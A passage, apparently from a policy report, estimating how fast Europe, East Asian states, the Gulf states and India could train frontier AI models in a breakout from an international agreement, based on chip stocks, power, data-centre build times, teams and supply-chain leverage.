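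A European share of 5 percent already looks high for the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of the year and would have 66 by the end if it grew 2.2-fold. Europe's 2 gigawatts would be 3 percent of that.

In a June 2026 comparison, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seemed to have less combined computing power than one American cluster, the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. The largest site in Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2, has 1.1 million H100e, so the reported European sites must together have had less than that.

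The American estimate of 38 million H100e implies a world stock of about 50 million. Three percent of that is 1.5 million, half of China's stock. A range of 0.8 to 3 million seems reasonable. The upper end allows for efficient chips, since 2 gigawatts could power 2 to 4 million H100e at the working range of 0.5 to 1 kilowatt each.

Most of these chips are in the Nordic countries. American companies probably run many of them, since they operate about half, by investment, of the data centre projects outside the United States. European operators may also depend on American customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that operators often lease new data centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster.

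The sites that Europeans clearly control are much smaller. The best-known public one is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs. It ranks fifth in the world on the TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but most companies don't submit their AI clusters to it. The French company Mistral probably has more AI compute at a single site than JUPITER has.

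The European Union also plans up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres that private consortia would build and run. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 accelerators for four of them and 100,000 for the other three, or 600,000 in total. At 3.9 H100e each, the average for Nvidia's 2026 chips, that would be 2.3 million H100e. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seven would more than double the EU's AI compute, which is consistent with a present stock of 1.5 million H100e for the whole continent.

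| Site | Owner | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Public | 24,000 | about 24,000 | Running |
| Mistral's first cluster, France | Mistral | 18,000 | about 45,000 | Running |
| Mistral's second cluster, France | Mistral | 13,800 | about 35,000 | Due in late 2026 |
| Alice Recoque, France | Public | – | – | Due in 2027 |
| Seven gigafactories | Private consortia | at least 600,000 | about 2.3 million | Mid-2028 at the earliest |

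### France

France has the strongest position of the four states because it has both chips and a team. Mistral employs 1,000 people and has trained models at its own 40-megawatt site south of Paris since early 2026, according to VentureBeat (2026). In late October it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web. Mistral probably belongs in the group of developers 6 to 18 months behind the frontier, which would mean 3 to 12 months of preparation.

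NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first cluster has 18,000 "GB200 systems". If each system is a single GPU worth 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), the cluster has 45,000 H100e, about what 40 megawatts could power. Techzine describes 13,800 newer GB300 chips due in the second half of 2026. These would add about 35,000 H100e if they are in a separate cluster and already running.

With all 80,000 H100e, France could complete a run of Grok 4's size in six months and a run of 10^27 operations in a year. With only the first cluster, the larger run would take 21 months. The public machines would add little. GENCI (2025), the French supercomputing agency, describes researchers using its Jean Zay machine to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

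Mistral wants 200 megawatts across France and Sweden by 2027, enough for roughly 200,000 to 400,000 H100e, and 1 gigawatt by 2030. The gigawatt would cut a run of 10^28 operations to between five and ten months, but almost none of it exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. To finance it, Mistral is selling five-year commitments to companies such as ASML and to Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. ASML is also one of Mistral's main investors, so its order is weak evidence of wider demand.

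Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The French government could end that contract in a breakout, because the chips would be in French possession. It would then have to manage without further deliveries from Nvidia, so chips are the input that most limits France.

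### Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer would need 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's and 33 years for one of 10^28 operations, even if scientists gave up all their time on the machine. Germany also lacks a team at the frontier. Euronews (2026) describes the country's best-known model developer, Aleph Alpha, as focusing on government and regulated industries.

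If Germany could buy all the chips it wanted, its next constraint would be the time it takes to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre there takes 42 months from approval to operation, the longest of the ten countries they studied, compared with 24 months in the United States. A German team with experience of smaller models might be ready in one to two years, but would then have to wait for the data centre to be finished. Europe 2031 suggests saving time by reusing closed industrial sites that already have large grid connections.

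The United Kingdom has people who have trained frontier models, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But they work for an American company, largely on chips in other countries. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which would take almost 15 years to perform 10^27 operations. New sites typically take 34 months, and waits for a grid connection outside Scotland can be five years or more. The gigafactories have to be in EU countries, so Britain can't host one.

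The Netherlands is home to ASML but has no developer near the frontier. American companies own some of the country's largest data centres, such as Microsoft's at Middenmeer, which DW (2026) uses to illustrate the EU's dependence on American computing. Chips are the first constraint in the Netherlands too, and assembling a new team could take another two to four years.

The table below uses chip counts for France and Germany and invented figures for the other two. The pooled rows assume, as in the earlier central case, that 31 percent of the available chips can be used in a single training run. The times exclude preparation and negotiation.

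| Who takes part | H100e in the run | 10^27 operations | 10^28 operations | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 80,000 | 12 months | 9.9 years | Chips |
| Germany | 24,000 | 3.3 years | 33 years | Chips, then sites |
| United Kingdom | 50,000 (invented) | 19 months | 16 years | Chips, then grid connections |
| Netherlands | 20,000 (invented) | 4.0 years | 40 years | Chips, then a team |
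| All of Europe, without American-run sites | 240,000 | 4 months | 3.3 years | Agreement for the smaller run, chips for the larger |
| All of Europe, with American-run sites | 470,000 | 2 months | 1.7 years | American consent, then as above |

The last row is hard to reconcile with a breakout, because the US government would have to let its companies' chips be used in a project meant to break an agreement that the United States had probably signed. If the European governments seized those sites instead, the result would fall between the last two rows, depending on how many chips they captured in working order.

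### The time needed to agree

For a small run of 10^27 operations, France alone needs 12 months and the European pool without American-run sites needs four, so the pool finishes first only if the governments can agree on the project and link their chips within eight months. For 10^28 operations, the governments could spend six years negotiating and the pool would still finish before France alone.

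The gigafactories show how long joint decisions can take. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in hosting one, but the formal call for tenders came only on July 30, 2026. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, set a deadline of November 12 in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), with selection in early 2027 and operation within another 18 months. The deadline then moved to December 3. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by that December.

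In November the organisers again extended the deadline for one of the two lots, to February 4, 2027, to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). That is 20 months after the expressions of interest. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported a mid-2028 target for operation, but sites in the extended lot now seem more likely to open in late 2028.

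A single company can move much faster. According to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the company started procurement in April 2025 and began using the first chips in production in February 2026, ten months later. But Mistral was buying far fewer chips, and it put them in a site that a partner helped build.

Funding is one cause of the delay. The headline cost of the gigafactories is about €30 billion, of which private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states have to match, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. France plans to contribute about €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders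 to create several AI Gigafactories*), but each still has to secure domestic funding.

Governments would probably move faster in a crisis, especially if they only had to share existing chips. A delay of 3 to 12 months seems plausible in that case, though this is a guess. A smaller group, perhaps France and two or three Nordic countries, could agree sooner and would still have a large part of the continent's chips.

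### The case that Europe could reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues make the most detailed argument for a pooled effort. They expect that the existing and planned compute of European and other middle-sized powers, if pooled, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years. They propose a few core facilities, with other sites contributing through distributed training. They argue that the group wouldn't have to match American spending because it could try to develop better algorithms, and they point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. CERN and Airbus show that European governments can run large technical projects together.

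The argument is strongest if an agreement stops the frontier from advancing. In their own figures it advances quickly, with the cost of the leading training run rising from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028 and that of the leading cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. Open Future puts the cost of a gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, about a quarter of the price of the 2028 cluster. Mistral raised €3 billion in a record funding round in September 2026. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that part of the money will go to frontier research. The whole sum would cover about 60 percent of the cost of a leading cluster in 2026.

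The plans have also slipped. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. If the largest training run in mid-2026 was the size of Grok 4's and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading run in mid-2028 will use about 1.25 × 10^28 operations. One large gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the 2026 average would take two and a half years to complete that run. All seven working together would take about five months, during which the size of the leading run would roughly double. Faster chips may be available by then, but American developers would have them too.

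European governments may not be able to use all seven. The EU's commitment to buy computing time is capped at 17 percent of the cost of each site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match it. If time is shared in proportion to money, governments might be sure of only about a third of the computing time. The tender also lets large cloud companies act as main customers and keep operational control of the capacity they use, outside the project's sovereignty conditions. In a breakout, a host government could legally take over the whole site, though the usual discount would apply to equipment that a foreign company operates.

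The chips will probably be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to such hardware. That assumption is reasonable if Washington tolerates the project, but a breakout that began before mid-2028 could stop the deliveries and leave Europe with half-empty data centres.

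Abecassis and colleagues think that a large share of the most-cited AI researchers, perhaps a majority, might be willing to join, because 87 of the top 100 have ties to countries other than the United States and China. Some of the 87 already live in those countries. Sheehan and Zhuang found that about 10 percent of Chinese researchers in the United States moved in six years. At that rate, at most nine of the 87 would come in six years, with one or two in the first year.

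Higher pay and a project they believed in might attract more, but Europe would have to compete with American companies that can give each researcher far more chips for experiments. Europe may not need many of the 87, though. DeepSeek's core team has a few dozen people, and Mistral already gives Europe an experienced team to build around. Another million chips would shorten a European breakout much more than another twenty famous researchers would.

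### ASML as leverage

ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography machines gives Europe influence over how many advanced chips everyone else can make. Europe 2031 estimates that the world will have around 700 of these machines by 2031. If ASML keeps making about 60 a year, it has yet to deliver about 300 of them. Ending all deliveries now would reduce the number in use in 2031 by about 40 percent.

Stopping sales of new ASML machines would do little to stop a breakout lasting a year, because the machines already installed would keep printing wafers. Withdrawing service could have a faster effect. ASML's machines run around the clock and its engineers have to diagnose faults quickly, according to company representatives at a Mistral event covered by VentureBeat. Chinese foundries also use older ASML machines that need parts and maintenance. It is hard to say how long a foundry could manage without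 ASML's help, and SMIC has had years to prepare for losing it.

The Netherlands holds most of the leverage because its government issues the export licences for ASML's machines. The Dutch could act without waiting for the rest of Europe, but they would then face American pressure alone. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by withholding a part that no other company supplies.

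Lithography is only one stage of chipmaking. ASML's main customers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and Europe has no large maker of AI chips or high-bandwidth memory. Intel uses EUV machines at its factory in Ireland, but Intel is American and the factory makes ordinary processors. Even if the Netherlands kept every new machine, Europe would need at least five years to build foundries, packaging plants and memory factories and staff them with people who know how to run them.

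Europe could use its position in the supply chain to bargain for earlier access to chips. Europe 2031 describes an alternative future in which governments do this, speed up construction and reach 15 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031, or about 55 gigawatts. Even if governments chose this course in 2026, most of the additional capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031.

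## Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make parts that every frontier developer needs, but each probably has fewer AI chips installed than one large American site such as Colossus 2. Any of them would need many years to complete a training run of 10^28 operations using only the chips it has now. It is harder to estimate how much sooner one of them could finish if it kept the chips it now exports.

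### Who makes what

TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (cited in Taipei Times, 2026). It also does most of the packaging that joins processors to memory, using a method called CoWoS. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Supply was still short in the third quarter, when Nvidia and Apple took most of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). New packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

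Taiwanese companies also build many of the servers. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of Taiwan's $574 billion in exports from January to August 2026 (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*). That is about $190 billion, though the category also includes ordinary computers.

South Korea's strength is memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent (박, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, 2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). Which company leads hardly matters for a breakout estimate, because together they have about four-fifths of the market. Neither can expand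 quickly, since most big new memory factories won't open until 2028 (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

Japan supplies Taiwan and South Korea with chipmaking equipment and materials. It accounts for 26 percent of the equipment and 12 percent of the materials, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), and two Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Evertiq also gives Japan 17 percent of wafer fabrication, the same as South Korea, but this includes older kinds of chip. Japan has no factory that mass-produces leading processors. Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, is building a 2-nanometre foundry in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. It made its first test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

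Hosting a factory doesn't by itself give a government control over it, as Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report*. Micron, for example, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, and either government would have to seize the plants in working order to use them.

### If Taiwan kept the chips

Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 1.9 million a month. That monthly output is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. Google's TPUs would add almost 700,000 H100e a month at the third-quarter rate.

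Nearly all of this passes through Taiwan. TSMC also makes wafers in Arizona, but at least some of those still go to Taiwan for packaging. The table shows what Taiwan could do with Nvidia's chips alone once it had installed them, under the usual working assumptions.

| Output kept | H100e | Time for 10^28 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.9 million | 11 months | 0.4–0.9 GW |
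| One month | 1.9 million | 5 months | 1–1.9 GW |
| Three months | 5.8 million | 50 days | 3–6 GW |

The chips would be new, nearly identical and not yet in use, so most of the discounts for pooling private chips wouldn't apply. Taiwan also wouldn't need to keep production going for long. If chips spend about a month on the island in packaging, testing and server assembly (an assumed figure), a government that seized all the chips at those stages would have enough on the first day.

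Some obstacles would matter sooner than others. American companies own the designs, but TSMC holds the masks, the stencils from which it prints each chip. TSMC could keep printing Nvidia's current chips without Nvidia's help, but it would not get the next generation. Contracts may be a weaker barrier than expected. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the company had no formal legal contract with TSMC after 30 years of business (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*). If TSMC printed chips without Nvidia, it would lose its customers' trust and most of its future orders.

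Memory would run short sooner. South Korea could stop sending HBM to Taiwan within days and sell it to packaging plants elsewhere. Malaysia already received 22 percent of Korean HBM exports in September. Taiwan would have only the HBM that had already arrived, plus whatever it could get from Micron's plants. If it somehow got all of Micron's output, which is 18 percent of world supply, it could support roughly 4 million H100e a year, but some of that memory comes from Japan.

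Server assembly is less of a problem for Taiwan than for its neighbours, although Taiwanese companies do part of the work in Mexico and the United States. Reliance on imported machines would cause problems more slowly. American companies supply 47 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment and 68 percent of its chip design software and related intellectual property, according to Evertiq, and ASML supplies the EUV machines. Without foreign engineers and spare parts, TSMC's factories would probably keep running for some months as more and more machines went out of service.

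The largest obstacle is Taiwan's reliance on American weapons, and on the possibility of American help, to deter an attack by China. Many people think its chip industry adds to that protection, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Lawfare suggests that the shield may already be changing as American export controls cut China off from Taiwan's best chips. If Taiwan's government kept Nvidia's output for itself, it would be taking it mainly from American companies when it most needed American help. Taipei seems unlikely to do this against Washington's wishes.

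It also would not put Taiwan ahead. The United States would lose new deliveries, but its installed chips could finish the same run in 33 days, according to the earlier central estimate.

### Chips and models at home

**South Korea** has by far the largest order. In October 2025 Nvidia promised it 260,000 GPUs, with 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. At 2.5 to 3.9 H100e each, the full order would equal 650,000 to 1 million H100e. A run of 10^28 operations would then take 10 to 15 months.

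Only part of the order has arrived. The science minister said in November that the government had secured computing capacity equal to about 21,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that the rest of its share would come by early 2027. The secured capacity may not have been installed by then. By September the government had allocated 10,104 GPUs, equal to about 20,000 H100e, to research and industry projects, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. In May the government chose three companies for a further GPU project worth 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion), as 최 (2026) reports in *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*.

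Unfinished sites may delay the remaining chips. The National AI Computing Center is supposed to provide 15,000 of the government's chips, but workers broke ground only in August 2026 (한 (2026), *정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*). Naver's project with Nvidia starts with 55 megawatts in 2027 and grows to 200 by 2028, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026). The full 200 megawatts would still power only 200,000 to 400,000 H100e. Huang's departure adds some doubt about delivery, because Elon Musk and others say that many of his deals were verbal. The day after he resigned, however, Nvidia told the ministry that it would still deliver all 260,000 chips.

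Telecompaper reports that only 51.8 percent of the government's existing chips were in use in September, but a vice minister said in November that the 10,000 chips had arrived and were in use (CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026)). He may have meant that the government had assigned them all to projects. Low use is bad for Korean industrial policy, but it would make the chips easier to take over in a breakout.

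South Korea also has the most experienced developers of the three. A summary of Epoch AI's data in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists nine notable language models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 104 from the United States and 62 from China. South Korea ranks third in that data and on Stanford's stricter list. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to build national models and planned to narrow them to two. One of the five, SK Telecom, announced a model with 519 billion parameters that December. It seems a fair guess that the best Korean teams would need three to 12 months of preparation, though they could be further behind.

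**Taiwan** builds AI servers for export but has few of its own. In May 2025 Nvidia, the server maker Foxconn and the government announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell chips, or about 25,000 H100e. Foxconn later said the first site, of 27 megawatts, would be ready in the first half of 2026. Taiwan's public language model, TAIDE, began as a version of Meta's Llama with further training, so it doesn't show that its developers could train a frontier model from scratch.

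**Japan** had somewhat more AI chips in 2025. The public ABCI 3.0 system has 6,128 H200 chips, and SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of several generations. The Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2024, so Japan has some relevant experience at a much smaller scale. According to Asia Times, Japan's national strategy concentrates on physical AI such as robotics. This gives it less reason to build the very large clusters that a breakout would need.

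### Gas and helium after Hormuz

Taiwan and South Korea import more than 90 percent of their energy and Japan more than 80 percent. In late February 2026, fighting around Iran stopped much of the shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Natural gas exports fell by 95 percent, according to a UN trade analysis described in Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). In June, Taiwan's state oil company said that gas from Qatar could start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026).

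Chip plants also need helium to cool wafers, and Qatar extracts it from its natural gas. Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. It got nearly 88 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). The helium shortage was still serious in October (VnExpress, *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, 2026).

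Even so, AI chip production kept growing. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis could slow data centre construction but probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, and later figures support this. Taiwan's exports in the first eight months of 2026 were 44 percent higher than a year before. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but Epoch AI also found that TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters. Chipmakers evidently found or had stored enough gas and helium to keep their most profitable lines running.

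They did so partly by turning to the United States for helium (Yu, 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*). The change protects the factories' helium supply from another war in the Gulf, but it gives Washington another material it could withhold if Taiwan or South Korea diverted chips.

A fuel embargo would be a more immediate threat to Taiwan, which gets about half of its electricity from gas and requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply. The training run would need 1 to 1.9 gigawatts in the one-month case, out of Taiwan's peak demand of around 40, so the government could probably keep it going by rationing power to other users. TSMC's factories use roughly 3 gigawatts and might have to close, which would free power for the run but end the supply of new chips.

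### Frontier powers or single links

The diversion figures suggest that these states are weeks away from having enough chips. But the historian Chris Miller argues in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* that every country, even the two leading ones, is still far from being able to make all the semiconductors it needs by itself. Both can be right, because a state with enough chips for one training run still needs a continuing supply of new ones to stay at the frontier as it advances.

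Taiwan could get the stock of chips fairly easily, but it would still need a team and sites with at least a gigawatt of power. By the earlier rough table, building a team takes one to two years for a country that has trained only much smaller models. Adding a five-month training run gives a breakout time of about one and a half to two and a half years. That is far shorter than the decades Taiwan would need with its installed chips, but much too long to be a sudden leap to the frontier.

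South Korea fits the single-link description least well. Samsung makes HBM and also runs a foundry, whose 4-nanometre process already produces the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks. The Korean start-up Rebellions has designed an AI chip for that process. Suppose South Korea began with 100,000 H100e and spent six months switching lines to such a chip, after which Samsung made 10,000 wafers a month, each with 30 good processors half as fast as an H100 (all figures are invented). This would add 150,000 H100e a month, about twice Huawei's rate in 2026, and South Korea would finish 10^28 operations after roughly 16 months. The result depends heavily on Samsung's yields and on continued deliveries from Japan. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running, but Japan was only requiring licences, and a full embargo would be much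 harsher.

Japan can slow Taiwan and South Korea more easily than it can speed up its own progress. It could stop shipping them wafers and chemicals, but keeping those materials would not give it the chips to train a model. Even if Rapidus meets its schedule, it will need several years to reach high volumes, and Japan would still need HBM from Micron's plant in Hiroshima or from abroad.

The stocks below are rough guesses, and the times leave out both diversion and preparation.

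| | Installed H100e | 10^28 operations | Binding input at one year | Binding input at five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 26 years | Experienced team and powered sites, if it diverts output; otherwise chips | HBM, then service for imported machines |
| South Korea | 100,000 | 8 years | Finished AI chips | Advanced processors, because of Samsung's yields and imported machines |
| Japan | 40,000 | 20 years | Finished AI chips | Advanced processors from Rapidus |

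Taiwan and South Korea could reach frontier AI sooner by working together than either could alone. Taiwan could divert a month's output of chips, and South Korea could supply the memory and an experienced team. With three to 12 months of preparation and a five-month training run, they might finish a frontier model in 8 to 17 months, provided they found enough power in time. Both would be defying the United States, which they rely on for their defence. Japan, which also depends on the United States for defence, could cut off their materials.

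## The Gulf states, India and other states short of one input

The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and a very large data centre under construction, but American companies will run most of its AI chips and the US government licenses all of them. India has a large pool of engineers but very few chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, treats chips, data centres, energy, capital, talent and network connections as separate constraints on who can train a frontier model. A state that does well on most of these can still be years from reaching frontier AI.

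### What is running in the UAE

Most figures for Gulf compute refer to planned capacity. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the project's leader. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

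The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected on October 26, so they may not be running yet. At 0.5 to 1 kilowatt per H100e, they would power 200,000 to 400,000 H100e.

Companies have documented much less capacity. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had chips in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. If it has installed all of these, the two groups total about 26,000 H100e.

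Electricity is unlikely to hold the UAE back. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full 5-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The first gigawatt would therefore need about 5 percent of current demand.

### The licence terms

The 2025 deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. That is equivalent to 1.3 to 2 million H100s, depending on the chip model. Press reports at the time said a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

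The first licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 here means a single GPU worth 2.5 H100e, each company could buy about 88,000 H100e.

In return for American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that writing down the security standards encourages other emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

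### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

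If the UAE attempted a breakout with dispersed chips, it would need fast links between the sites before it could use all the sites for one training run. But rivals would find the chips harder to inspect or destroy.

The war seems to have done less damage to investment. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. By November, however, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, which had just signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

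### What remains for the UAE alone

The table applies the earlier discount for foreign control to a one-year open breakout, using the same invented weights as before. It assumes that the first 200 megawatts open by the end of 2026 with 300,000 H100e, and that these include all of G42's licensed chips.

| Chips in the UAE | H100e | Weight | Usable H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's own | 88,000 | 1.0 | 88,000 |
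| Rest of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts | 212,000 | 0.3 | 64,000 |
| Microsoft's | 26,000 | 0.3 | 8,000 |
| **Total** | **326,000** | | **160,000** |

With 160,000 H100e, a run of 10^28 operations would take five years. In practice, the UAE would probably have either 88,000, if it failed to take over the American-run chips, or 326,000, if it captured them all in working order. The run would take nine years with 88,000 and 2.4 years with 326,000. A run of 10^27 operations would take 11 months with the smaller number and three months with the larger.

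The UAE would also need a team. Its best-known large model is Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained on chips rented from Amazon and released in 2023. Training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter for each of its 3.5 trillion training tokens. Grok 4 took about 130 times as many. By the earlier rough table, a team with this experience needs one to two years of preparation, so for the smaller run the UAE is limited more by people than by chips.

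Seizing Stargate UAE might also give the government the weights of frontier models, which would be more valuable than the chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished site will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If OpenAI stores their weights on the site, a government that captured them could start from the frontier. OpenAI would presumably encrypt the weights, and could erase the keys if it had any warning, but this risk deserves at least as much attention as the number of chips.

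### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 83 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the plan.

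If Humain has received and installed all of its 35,000 licensed chips, Saudi Arabia could complete 10^28 operations in about nine years. The country has less experience than the UAE in training large models, so a breakout in the next two years seems very unlikely.

### India's chips

Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in 2024, India's government pays private companies to provide researchers with computing time at low prices. It doesn't own most of the chips. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, puts the total at more than 38,000 GPUs. The first round of bids covered 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, and a new round will add 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The other chips include some weaker ones, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, and some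 stronger ones. A reasonable guess for the whole stock is 40,000 H100e.

India's 40 public supercomputers add little computing power. Their combined speed is 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). If that figure refers to 64-bit arithmetic, as is usual for supercomputers, about 1,000 H100s could match it.

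Private companies have much larger plans. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, has announced 95,000 Nvidia GPUs for Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. Those GPUs would equal 240,000 to 370,000 H100e. Reliance's planned site would have 1.1 million H100e. Google is investing $15 billion in a data centre hub at Visakhapatnam, but the hub will be under American control. Excluding the Reliance site, TRG's list gives India about 100,000 H100e, which may still include other unfinished projects.

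India doesn't use all the chips it has. A senior official told Business Standard that there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government will probably let the companies sell time to foreign customers. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August 2026, which all 38,000 chips running together could supply in ten days. Weak demand is a problem for the Mission, but it would make the chips easy to take over in a breakout.

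Sahdev argues that the Mission spends too much on computing, which takes over 40 percent of the budget, and should spend more on data in India's many languages. Chips lose value quickly, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI keeps falling without any help from India. This is a good argument about public spending in ordinary times, but in a breakout, falling prices wouldn't help a country that nobody would sell to.

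### India's models and researchers

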